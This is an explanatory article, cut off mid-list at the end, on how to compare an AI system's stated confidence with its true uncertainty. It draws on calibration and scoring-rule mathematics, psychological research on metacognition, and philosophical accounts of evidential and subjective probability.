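# Comparing an AI system's stated uncertainty with its true uncertainty

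## What does it mean for an AI system to know how uncertain it is?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that measures how uncertain a prediction is. A weather service does this when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model, a program that generates text, does it when it adds "I'm 90% sure" to an answer. That number or phrase is the system's stated uncertainty. It should match the system's true uncertainty, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore compare it with observable proxies, such as the share of correct answers on a test, but different proxies often give different results.

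Suppose a user asks a language model for the birth year of a little-known painter, and the model answers 1961 and says it is 90% sure. A researcher then asks the model the same question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets 1961 six times. The researcher also tests the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and which the developers kept out of training. The model is right on 70% of the questions where it says it is 90% sure. Finally, the researcher puts the question about the painter to five separately trained models, and two of them answer 1961.

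Researchers disagree about which number, if any, should be called the true uncertainty that the statement should have matched. The 70% describes a whole class of questions, and this painter may be far more obscure than the typical subject in that class. The 60% describes how often one model gives the same answer, and a model that learned a wrong date from a popular website might repeat it ten times out of ten. The 40% depends on which five models the researcher asked. If all five had learned from that website, they would share its mistake. A person holding the painter's birth certificate would put the probability that the birth year is 1961 at either 100% or 0%.

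### How a language model arrives at an answer and a confidence

Language modelling is the task of predicting the next word or character in a document. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also describes it as assigning a probability to any text, which is equivalent. In practice, the model works with tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

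Suppose the model is about to state the painter's birth year. It puts a probability of 0.95 on the token "19" and, after "19", a probability of 0.63 on "61", with most of the remainder on "64" and "59". Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.6 for "1961". Over many runs, sampling from these probabilities would produce "1961" roughly six times in ten, which is why the same model can give different answers to the same question.

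One complication is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of a single string can therefore be well below the probability of the answer, so researchers usually group strings by meaning before counting them. Another complication arises when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once it has written a paragraph concluding that the year is 1961, the token "61" will be close to certain, even if the paragraph could easily have reached a different year.

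Researchers have several ways of getting a confidence out of such a system.

| Method | What the researcher does | In the painter example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | 0.6 for the string "1961" |
| P(True) | Shows the model the question and its own answer, then reads the probability of the token "True" | The probability of "True" for 1961 |
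| Stated number | Asks the model for a percentage | "90%" |
| Hedging words | Interprets the wording of the answer | "Probably 1961" |
| Abstention | Allows the model to decline | "I don't know" |
| Repeated samples | Asks again and counts the matching answers | 6 of 10 |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right | A score for this answer |

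*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls stated numbers and hedging words explicit confidence, and calls the measures that researchers infer from token likelihoods implicit confidence. The two can disagree because the model generates "90%" token by token, just as it generated "1961", and nothing forces the "90" to match the 0.6. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find token likelihoods better than stated numbers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues also describe a common pattern of round, overconfident stated numbers. Stated numbers remain popular partly because many commercial systems do not expose the token probabilities or activations that some other methods need.

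Readers interpret hedging words differently. "Probably" might mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* raises another concern, about where the words come from. Training on human preferences between answers shapes how a model hedges, yet people read its hedges as reports of belief, as they would a colleague's. Abstention conveys even less. If a system answers only when its confidence passes some threshold, declining to answer shows only that its confidence fell short, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

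### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses an unfamiliar coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Even if you knew the coin was exactly fair, you could not predict the next flip, and learning more about the coin would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. After a handful of flips, you still do not know whether the coin is fair or slightly biased, but further flips reduce this uncertainty.

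Language tasks involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A question with several equally valid answers leaves a model with aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little written material, where more multilingual training data would help. If only one painter has the name in question, uncertainty about the birth year seems almost purely epistemic, since a visit to an archive would settle it. If two painters share the name, part of the uncertainty comes from the question itself, and the system could remove that part by asking the user which painter they meant, but not by reading more about either one. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, see cases like this as a reason to doubt that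 the distinction holds in conversation, because what counts as irreducible depends on whether the system may ask the user questions.

A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. If one person has flipped a coin 10 times and seen 5 heads, and another has flipped it 1,000 times and seen 500, both should give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. Statisticians express the difference between them with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the coin's probability of heads. If both people began by treating every value as equally likely, both distributions are centred on 50%, but the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points after 10 flips and about 1.6 points after 1,000. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) uses a second-order distribution to represent the learner's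 epistemic state, with a tighter concentration meaning more certainty about the true probabilities.

Kirchhof and colleagues use the extreme case of a learner who knows that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and considers the two equally likely. This learner's forecast for the next flip is again 50%. One flip would make the learner certain, but would hardly change the forecast of the person who has already seen 1,000 flips.

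### Scoring a confidence

Researchers compare a system's confidence in its answers with whether those answers are right. The best-known test is calibration. A system is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. The model in the painter example is not calibrated, because only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence on held-out questions are right. Calibration is measured over groups of answers, so it can't show whether the confidence in a single answer was appropriate. Lin and colleagues also note that a system that always reports its own overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes.

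Finding a system's mistakes requires discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidences of 95%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 80% and 50%. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every confidence would not change the AUROC, but it would completely change the calibration. Real systems can discriminate fairly well and still be badly calibrated. On a multiple-choice test that Steyvers and Peters use as an illustration, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had an AUROC of 0.778, but its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

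A proper scoring rule grades each probability against the outcome in such a way that reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the simplest example. It is the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Let q be the real probability that the answer is correct, and p the probability the system reports. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

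q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability p. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected penalty. If q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25.

Squaring matters because, if the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, the best policy would be to claim certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1. Lin and colleagues add that the Brier score covers both of the earlier tests, because it breaks down into a term for calibration, a term that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and a remainder set by the base rate.

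The proof takes q as given, however. If q is the system's internal probability, the rule rewards reporting q, even if q is a poor estimate. A proper scoring rule therefore does not determine whether the painter model should have said 60% or 70%.

### Monitoring, control and the view from psychology

Psychologists had studied people's knowledge of their own knowledge for decades before anyone asked a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. Georghiades (2004) traces the word "metacognition" to the psychologist John Flavell, who introduced it in the early 1970s and modelled it on "metamemory", a term he had coined for memory alone. Later work often borrows the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides mental processes into two levels. The object-level carries out tasks such as memorising or recalling, and the meta-level holds a model of the object-level.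 In an AI system, this would be a self-model, meaning whatever lets the system predict its own knowledge, errors or answers.

Information flows between the levels in both directions. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. A student who senses that she has not understood a chapter is monitoring, and her decision to read it again is control. "Metacognition" has no settled definition for language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found researchers using the word for anything from assessing competence from internal states to simply revising a draft, though it too organises the field around a loop of monitoring and control.

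Wrong confidence does harm when a model uses it to decide what to do. Suppose that giving the wrong birth year is five times as bad as having to search an archive, and that the search always finds the right year. The model should then search whenever its chance of error is above 20%, so it should answer at once if the right confidence is 90%, but search if it is 70%, 60% or 40%. The right response also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If a request is ambiguous, the model should ask the user what they mean, whereas if a fact is missing, it should search or hand the matter to someone better informed. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that a single number is not enough to choose the right response. Liu and colleagues give a clinical example, in which a system that lacks key information about a patient may need to say "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician.

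Psychology has not found a way to check a person's stated confidence against their true confidence. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, and people's introspective reports as data to be explained. They compare this to an optician studying a telescope to learn where it distorts, instead of trusting the view through it. The distortions can be large. In one experiment they describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it in an upcoming test, and then recalled 49% of the items.

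It is also unclear what people base judgments of their own knowledge on. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) contrasts two accounts of the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory even though it will not come. In Koriat's account, people cannot directly check whether the memory is there. They try to retrieve the answer, notice how much comes to mind, and infer from this whether they know it. In the older account, an internal monitor checks for the memory directly, much as a computer can look through a directory of file names without opening the files.

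Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested the idea with general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen because they tend to bring wrong answers to mind. In the first experiment, 36 students tried to answer 95 questions, rated their chances of picking out each correct answer from four options, and then took that multiple-choice test. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that readily prompted answers, whether or not the answers were right. It predicted success on questions that mostly prompted correct answers, but the relationship disappeared or reversed on questions that mostly prompted wrong ones. Koriat concluded that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they retrieve, so even the subject cannot supply the missing standard.

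Psychologists also have to compare confidence with accuracy, and they run into similar problems. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a person who rates every answer as low confidence out of shyness. Such ratings are a poor measure of how well that person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of this ability on existing data. All of them fell, as they should, when Rahnev corrupted the confidence ratings, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave unstable results when the same people returned for another session.

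Researchers can ask a language model the same question ten times without it having any memory of the earlier attempts, which psychologists cannot do with a person. In the painter example, this gives a figure of 60%, which can be compared with the 70% from the held-out questions.

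## Which quantity would count as the true uncertainty?

Whether the painter model should have said 60% or 70% depends on how true uncertainty is defined, and several definitions are in use. Some researchers measure how far a prediction falls short of the best possible one. Others measure the spread of the system's own beliefs, or how risky the prediction is given the data. Philosophers have asked what the evidence supports, or what a person's willingness to bet reveals about their state of mind. These definitions can give different numbers for the same prediction.

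### One forecast, three numbers

The differences are easiest to see when a system predicts a quantity. Suppose a system forecasts the dawn temperature in a remote valley where few people have taken readings. For a given kind of weather, dawn temperatures there have a true mean, and single readings scatter around it with a variance of 1. The system, an ensemble of separately trained models, forecasts 5 °C, and its members' forecasts have a variance of 0.25. A statistician uses the same few readings, along with knowledge of how temperatures vary across valleys, to work out how plausible each value of the true mean is. The resulting distribution has a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 4. The true mean happens to be 5 °C.

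Let a be the forecast, μ the true mean and σ² the variance of the scatter. Under squared loss, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the reading, and the expected penalty is

σ² + (μ − a)².

Even a forecaster who knew μ would have an expected squared error of σ², so σ² is the aleatoric part. The remainder, (μ − a)², is the regret, which is how much worse the forecast does in expectation than the best forecast one could make knowing the true process. Here the regret is (5 − 5)² = 0.

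Regret suits anyone who cares about how well a system performs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) judges estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they identify regret. Regret also exposes a system that has plenty of data but is badly built, because confidence does not lower the penalty. However, a system can have zero regret by luck. When data are scarce, a prediction may happen to match the truth, but the learner cannot know this from the data. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to defining uncertainty as regret. Averaging the error over many imagined training sets would remove the luck. Wizgall and colleagues object that this average describes training sets the system never saw, and so misses what its actual data did and did not cover.

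Another definition uses the spread of the system's own posterior, meaning the range of values it still considers plausible after learning from the data. If the ensemble represents that posterior, the epistemic uncertainty is

Var_own(μ) = 0.25.

This fits the idea that uncertainty is a state of the system, and the system can compute it without outside help. But the number doesn't have to reflect how accurate the prediction is. As Wizgall and colleagues point out, a model too simple to fit its data can make a poor prediction with very little spread. In the valley, the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.5 °C, and the statistician's best estimate is four of those standard deviations from the system's forecast. Such a small spread also conflicts with the intuition that anyone with so few readings should be unsure.

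Wizgall and colleagues propose to keep the system's prediction but take the uncertainty from elsewhere. They use a reference posterior, which is the distribution over possible true processes that follows from the observed data and a correct account of which processes were plausible beforehand. In the example, this is the statistician's distribution. The posterior risk is the expected loss of the system's prediction, averaged over that distribution. Write m for the mean of the reference posterior. Under squared loss, the posterior risk is

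E_ref[σ²] + Var_ref(μ) + (a − m)² = 1 + 4 + (5 − 3)² = 9.

The 1 is aleatoric and the other 8 is epistemic. Half of the 8 comes from the shortage of readings, which leaves even the statistician unsure. The other half, which Wizgall and colleagues call the deployment gap, comes from the system's poor use of the readings it had. If the system had forecast 3 °C, the epistemic part would have been 4, the lowest any forecast could have made it.

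Defining true uncertainty as posterior risk fits the intuitions that scarce data should mean high uncertainty and that a badly fitted model should not count as certain just because it is confident. But this definition assigns the largest of the three numbers to a forecast that is exactly right. It also counts the system's mistake as part of its uncertainty, even though the system has no corresponding doubt. Wizgall and colleagues accept this because they intend posterior risk to be a standard for judging estimates and do not expect a system to compute it.

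The table shows how the three measures of epistemic uncertainty respond when the truth or the forecast changes and the ensemble's spread stays the same.

| Case | Regret | System's own spread | Epistemic part of posterior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 5, true mean 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Forecast 5, true mean 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Forecast 3, true mean 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

In the last row, the system's regret goes up even though it makes the best possible use of its readings, because it has given up a lucky guess.

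Regret and posterior risk are closely related, even though their values here are 0 and 8. The average of the regret (μ − 5)² over the statistician's distribution is exactly 8, so 8 is the best guess of the regret from the readings alone if wrong guesses incur a squared penalty. Paplhám and colleagues derive an equivalent decomposition. They also show that for a Bayesian system, one that updates a prior on its data by the rules of probability, the variance of its posterior equals the expected squared-loss regret under that posterior. If the system's prior and model are also correct, its posterior is the reference posterior, and this variance equals the epistemic part of the posterior risk.

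The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about which term is the true uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues treat the posterior risk, which is an expectation, as an estimate of the realised regret, whereas Wizgall and colleagues treat it as the target. Regret is the right quantity for adding up the harm that a system's errors did. Posterior risk is better for judging what the system should have said at the time, since nobody with those readings could have known that the regret was zero.

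### From a forecast to a percentage

The same decomposition applies to a stated confidence. Recall that the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q) for a stated confidence p and a real probability q. If the data leave q uncertain, with a mean of m, averaging the penalty over the plausible values of q gives

E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q) + (p − m)².

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the second reflects limited data, and the last is the deployment gap. The first two always add up to m(1 − m), whatever the split.

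Suppose a system says 90% when the data support 70%. Its expected penalty is 0.25, of which 0.04 is the deployment gap. If the question is whether a coin known to land heads 70% of the time will land heads, q is exactly 0.7 and the other 0.21 is all aleatoric. If the question is whether a painter was born in 1961, q is either 0 or 1 and the 0.21 is all epistemic. The best report is 70% in both cases, so a system that has to state only one percentage doesn't need to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. It does need the right m, which depends on the reference posterior.

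The statistician in the valley example knew how temperatures vary in general. Wizgall and colleagues get the equivalent in their experiments by generating the outcomes from a known prior, and they acknowledge that their targets depend on which family of priors they choose. Outside an experiment, outcomes such as painters' birth years aren't generated from a known prior, so someone has to specify which possibilities were plausible before the data came in, and how plausible each one was.

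### What the evidence supports

One answer is that the evidence alone determines the true uncertainty. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) defines the evidential probability of a claim as its prior probability conditional on the person's total evidence, which it identifies with everything the person knows. The reference posterior has the same structure, a prior updated on data, but evidential probability does not depend on what the system predicts. In the valley, the evidence supports a distribution for the true mean with a variance of 4, so the uncertainty is 4 whether the system forecasts 3 °C or 5 °C. On this view, forecasting 5 °C is a mistake about the evidence and does not add to the uncertainty, whereas the figure of 8 combines ignorance and error.

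It leaves open where the prior comes from. Williamson uses priors that treat every possibility as equally likely, mainly to avoid suspicion that the examples were rigged. For real questions, people usually start from how often similar claims turn out true, and then have to decide which claims count as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose the painter model is right on 70% of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, on 55% of those about painters, and on 35% of those about painters with fewer than ten web pages about them. This answer belongs to all three classes. The narrowest possible class contains only this answer, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%.

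*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the problem remains even if probabilities are only degrees of belief. It draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that the problem affects much more than the view that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats the 70%, the 55% or the 35% as a guide to belief still has to choose one of them, so the open question is which objective facts should constrain the belief.

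It is also unclear what a language model's evidence includes. Williamson recalls a philosopher's example from 1966, in which an examinee answers questions on English history correctly but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten that he ever had lessons on the subject. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows the answers. A model is in a similar position if the painter's birth certificate appeared once in its training text. The right confidence in a correct answer may be close to 100% if everything in that text counts as evidence, but far lower if only what the model can use to answer the question counts.

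Even clear evidence can mislead someone about whether they know something. Williamson shows this with a model of three possible situations in a row, x, y and z, in which a person can never rule out their own situation or its neighbours. A person in x can rule out z, so they know they are not in z. But for all they know they are in y, where they could not have ruled out z. If all the situations are equally likely beforehand, the probability on their evidence that they know they are not in z is only one half. Replacing y with 99 situations that the person cannot tell apart lowers it to 1 in 100, although the claim that they are not in z still has probability 1 on their evidence. If this is right, "How likely is the answer?" and "How likely is it that you know the answer?" can have very different correct answers, and a request for a confidence level might mean either question.

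A system might aim to state the confidence its evidence supports, or the evidential probability. Williamson (2008), in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, argues that nobody can always tell whether they are following a rule like that. He claims that people can always know they are obeying a rule only if the rule is trivial, and he extends this claim to rules about probabilities. If he is right, evidential probability can still be the right standard, but a system that tries to meet it may fail without being able to notice.

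### Inner states and bets

Another tradition rejects any standard outside the believer. In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it, with bets as the main example. The statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and began a treatise on probability with the words "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". *De Finetti was Right* (Nau, 2001) explains that this means probability has no objective existence and is found only in the minds of individuals. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate at which they would bet on it. On this definition, a system that would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the painter was born in 1961 has a probability of 90%, and there is no further fact for that number to match.

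The best argument for this view is that it lets researchers test whether a system is sincere. If a system says 90% but bets as if the chance were 60%, its statement misrepresents its uncertainty, whatever year the painter was born. The view is much less help with a system that sincerely bets at 90% on answers that turn out right 70% of the time. De Finetti did require that a person's bets not combine to guarantee a loss, but many different sets of bets meet that requirement. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes two commentators who regret that the slogan has led physicists, forensic scientists and others to suspect that "anything goes".

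Bets are also an imperfect guide to belief. Nau notes that they can depend on how much a person values money in different circumstances. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 20% chance of drought and would value a dollar twice as much in a drought as in a normal year. A ticket costs c dollars and pays one dollar if there is a drought. The farmer breaks even when 0.2 × 2 × (1 − c) = 0.8 × c, which makes c one third. An observer who inferred beliefs from bets would conclude that the farmer puts the chance of drought at 33%. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, adds the case of someone who refuses to bet on religious grounds but may still be highly confident that people who bet go to hell.

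Williamson also separates confidence from outright belief, which involves being disposed to rely on a claim when reasoning about what to do. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 can be 99.99% confident that it will lose without believing outright that it will. They rely only on the claim that the ticket has a 99.99% chance of losing, so they have made no mistake if it wins. A language model may likewise give "1961" a high probability and still check the date before using it, or give it a modest probability and rely on it throughout a biography.

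A model's inner state may not be a single number. The painter model puts 0.6 on the string "1961" and says 90%, and it might accept bets at 75%. Three years after the essay, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of these probabilities with one on which they express a consistency condition, as part of the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this reading, a system whose words and bets are inconsistent may have no single degree of belief for its statement to match.

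Even if a system has a definite inner confidence, it may not always be able to tell what that confidence is. Williamson argued in an earlier book that only trivial conditions are luminous, meaning that a person is in a position to know they are in the condition whenever they are in it. *Are We Luminous* defends this claim. The argument's standard example is a person who wakes up feeling cold and warms up so slowly that they cannot notice any change from one moment to the next. Suppose they can know that they feel cold whenever they do. A belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, so if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold a moment later, when they are almost as confident of it. Repeating this step implies that they still feel cold at noon, when in fact they are warm, so this assumption is false. At some point, they felt cold without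 being in a position to know it.

The same reasoning would apply to having an inner confidence of at least 80% if the system tracks its own state with limited precision. Whether it does is an empirical question, and *Are We Luminous* rests the human case on a similar empirical claim about how dispositions shape people's beliefs. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, disputes Williamson's version of the rule that knowledge must be safe from error, and argues that the correct version might not conflict with luminosity. Even if Williamson is right, the slow-warming argument only rules out perfect self-knowledge near a boundary, so a system could still report its inner confidence to within a few points.

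### Tying uncertainty to a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think much of the confusion comes from using two terms for more than two quantities. They say researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for both uncertainty about a model's parameters and the amount by which more data would reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. These two quantities can differ widely, since many settings of the parameters may produce the same prediction.

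Their remedy is to begin with a decision and a loss function, which says how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. The uncertainty in a set of beliefs is then the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from those same beliefs:

uncertainty = min over actions a of E[loss(a, z)],

where z is the unknown quantity. If the action is to name a single number under squared loss, the best choice is the mean, and the uncertainty is the variance. If it is to report a whole distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the uncertainty is Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory. The choice between variance and entropy is therefore not arbitrary, and two people facing different decisions may be right to use different measures.

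The reducible part of uncertainty can also be defined more precisely, as the expected fall in this quantity as new data come in. It therefore depends on which data the system will gather and how it learns from them.

Paplhám and colleagues likewise want researchers to name the decision that an estimate should support, and their results show why. Suppose a system has to forecast temperatures at two sites. On an exposed ridge, the aleatoric part of the expected loss is 9 and the regret is 1. In a sheltered bay, the aleatoric part is 1 and the regret is 4. If the system may decline one forecast to keep its average loss low, it should decline the ridge, where the total expected loss is 10, compared with 5 for the bay. If it can hand one site to someone who knows the true mean, it should hand over the bay, because that reduces the expected loss by 4 instead of 1. Paplhám and colleagues prove that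 when there are limits on both total loss and regret, the best rule ranks cases by a weighted sum, (1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × regret, with λ between one half and one. In this example, the bay ranks above the ridge when λ exceeds 8/11, or about 0.73.

Naming the decision therefore settles which measure of uncertainty to use, but not whose probabilities to use in it. Suppose a fruit grower in the valley will lose the whole crop if the dawn temperature falls below 0 °C, and can prevent this by covering the trees at a cost of 5% of the crop's value. If the system's beliefs follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 °C and a variance of 1.25, it puts the chance of frost at about 4 in a million. It would leave the trees uncovered, and its uncertainty, measured as expected loss, is almost zero. The statistician's bell curve has a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 5, which gives a 9% chance of frost. The statistician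 would cover the trees, with an expected loss of 5% of the crop's value. Someone who knew the true mean would leave them uncovered, so the system's choice has no regret.

In the painter example too, the harm of a wrong birth year and the effort of a trip to the archive set the threshold for searching, but they don't determine whether the chance of error is 10%, 30% or 40%. For a question with only right and wrong answers, that chance is all anyone needs to know about the answer, whatever they plan to do with it. A system that answers strangers can therefore state the chance without knowing their plans, as long as it has the right number.

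The decision-based view therefore shifts part of the problem to choosing which decision to consider and leaves the rest unsolved. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe the best action under a system's beliefs as optimal only in a subjective sense, which does not imply that those beliefs match reality. They warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model. They want a check against an outside source, such as a physical sensor or a human expert, but add that these sources can be wrong too.

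## Why do outcomes not reveal it, and when can they?

Suppose Alice and Bob are forecasting tosses of coins from a large bag. Alice knows every coin in the bag is fair. Bob thinks each coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance. Both give a 50% chance of heads on every toss, but Alice's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, while Bob's is entirely epistemic, because he expects that looking at both sides of a coin would tell him how it will land.

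If a referee tosses each coin once and then throws it away, the results can test the figure of 50%, but they can never show which of the two is right about the bag. Both expect about 500 heads from 1,000 coins, and both give every possible sequence of 1,000 results the same probability, 1 in 2^1000, so no sequence is evidence for one view over the other.

### Scoring a second-order report

A developer might still try to train a system to reveal its reason, by having it report a second-order distribution and penalising the report with a loss function based on the outcome. Alice's honest report puts all its weight on a heads probability of 0.5, and Bob's puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss function gives a system an incentive to report such a distribution honestly, as proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities.

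Let L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) be the penalties for a report R after each outcome. If the coin's heads probability is p, the expected penalty is p × L(R, heads) + (1 − p) × L(R, tails). A forecaster who is unsure of p averages this over their belief. Because p enters only as a multiplier, the average is

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails),

where m is the mean of the belief. The rest of the belief has dropped out. Alice and Bob both have a mean of 0.5, so any report has the same expected penalty for both of them. If Alice's honest report is the single best one for Alice, it is also the single best one for Bob, who would have to misreport to get it.

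One natural loss does reward Bob for misreporting. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between p and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), averaged over the reported distribution. Alice's report always incurs 0.25. Bob's honest report incurs 0.5, because half of its weight is always on the wrong extreme. Bob would score better by claiming to know that the coin is fair. Developers have tried to correct this by adding a penalty for reports that are too concentrated, but the reported spread then depends on the size of that penalty.

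The theorem that Bengs and colleagues state for questions with a fixed list of possible answers covers two types of loss. It states that a loss can't give a proper second-order scoring rule if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss is almost continuous in the report for every outcome, and one report has a lower loss than another after an outcome exactly when it gave that outcome a higher mean probability.
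- For some outcome y and two reports R and S, S gave y a lower mean probability than R but has a lower loss when y occurs. In addition, the sum of L(S, k) − L(S, y) over all other outcomes k is no larger than the same sum for R.

With only two outcomes, the second condition means that S has a lower loss than R whichever outcome occurs, so nobody trying to minimise the loss would report R, even if they believed it. Bengs and colleagues also prove a parallel theorem for numerical outcomes, and show that a well-known loss for training second-order predictors of numbers satisfies that theorem's second condition.

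The first condition rules out less than the theorem states. For a coin toss, the squared distance between the report's mean and the outcome satisfies the condition, yet an honest report always achieves the lowest expected penalty, so the rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because that would require the honest report to beat every other report, and all reports with the same mean tie. No second-order rule based on single outcomes can be strictly proper. This follows from the formula above, even for losses that neither condition covers.

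Honestly reporting the spread of a belief can therefore be one of the best policies under a loss, but no loss can make it the only one. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to start from a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the system reports.

### The probability of a single item

With enough coins, the referee can at least check whether heads come up half the time. A single outcome for one item can rule out only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

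Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of software that assesses a person's risk of becoming violent, with a typical best estimate of 26%. Suppose the software gives this figure to 100 people and 26 of them later commit a violent act. Each of the 100 may have had a 26% risk, or 26 may have been certain to become violent and the other 74 certain not to. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) states more generally that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, which may be unobservable, and that one person's outcome does not determine that person's risk.

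One response is to define the individual figure as the share of cases in which this person would become violent if history were rerun many times. Dawid finds this closer to science fiction than to science, since we only ever observe one history. He instead starts from individual risks and works out what they imply about frequencies in groups. This method gives essentially unique values for the individual risks, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. On this view, the software's 26% and a psychiatrist's 60% for the same person can both be correct, because the psychiatrist knows more. Similarly, 50% is right for someone who hasn't looked at Bob's coin but wrong for someone who has.

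More data doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied methods that use past cases to give an interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome in a new case. Barber required the interval to contain the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, averaged over new cases, whatever process produces the data. The results apply when no input repeats exactly, as with detailed medical scans.

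The reasoning resembles the disagreement between Alice and Bob. In one world, every patient has a 50% chance of recovery, while in another, each patient's recovery is already settled, with no pattern that a method could learn. If no two patients are alike, the records from these worlds look the same. In the settled world, every true probability is 0 or 1, so the intervals have to include those extremes to be right. Because the records look the same, the method has to give equally wide intervals in the 50% world. Barber proves that any interval with the required guarantee must also contain the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

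Barber also derives a minimum average length for the intervals, which does not depend on the number of past cases. If every true probability is 50%, the minimum is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A useless method can achieve this by answering "between 0% and 100%" nine times out of ten and giving an empty interval the tenth time. The minimum is lower when outcomes are nearly certain, falling to 0.25 if every true probability is 95%.

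These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible process. They leave several other things possible:

- **Estimates that rest on assumptions.** If similar inputs have similar probabilities, a method can average over near neighbours. Barber cites the best achievable error under such assumptions. For one standard version, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 1,000 times as much data with one feature, but a trillion times as much with ten.
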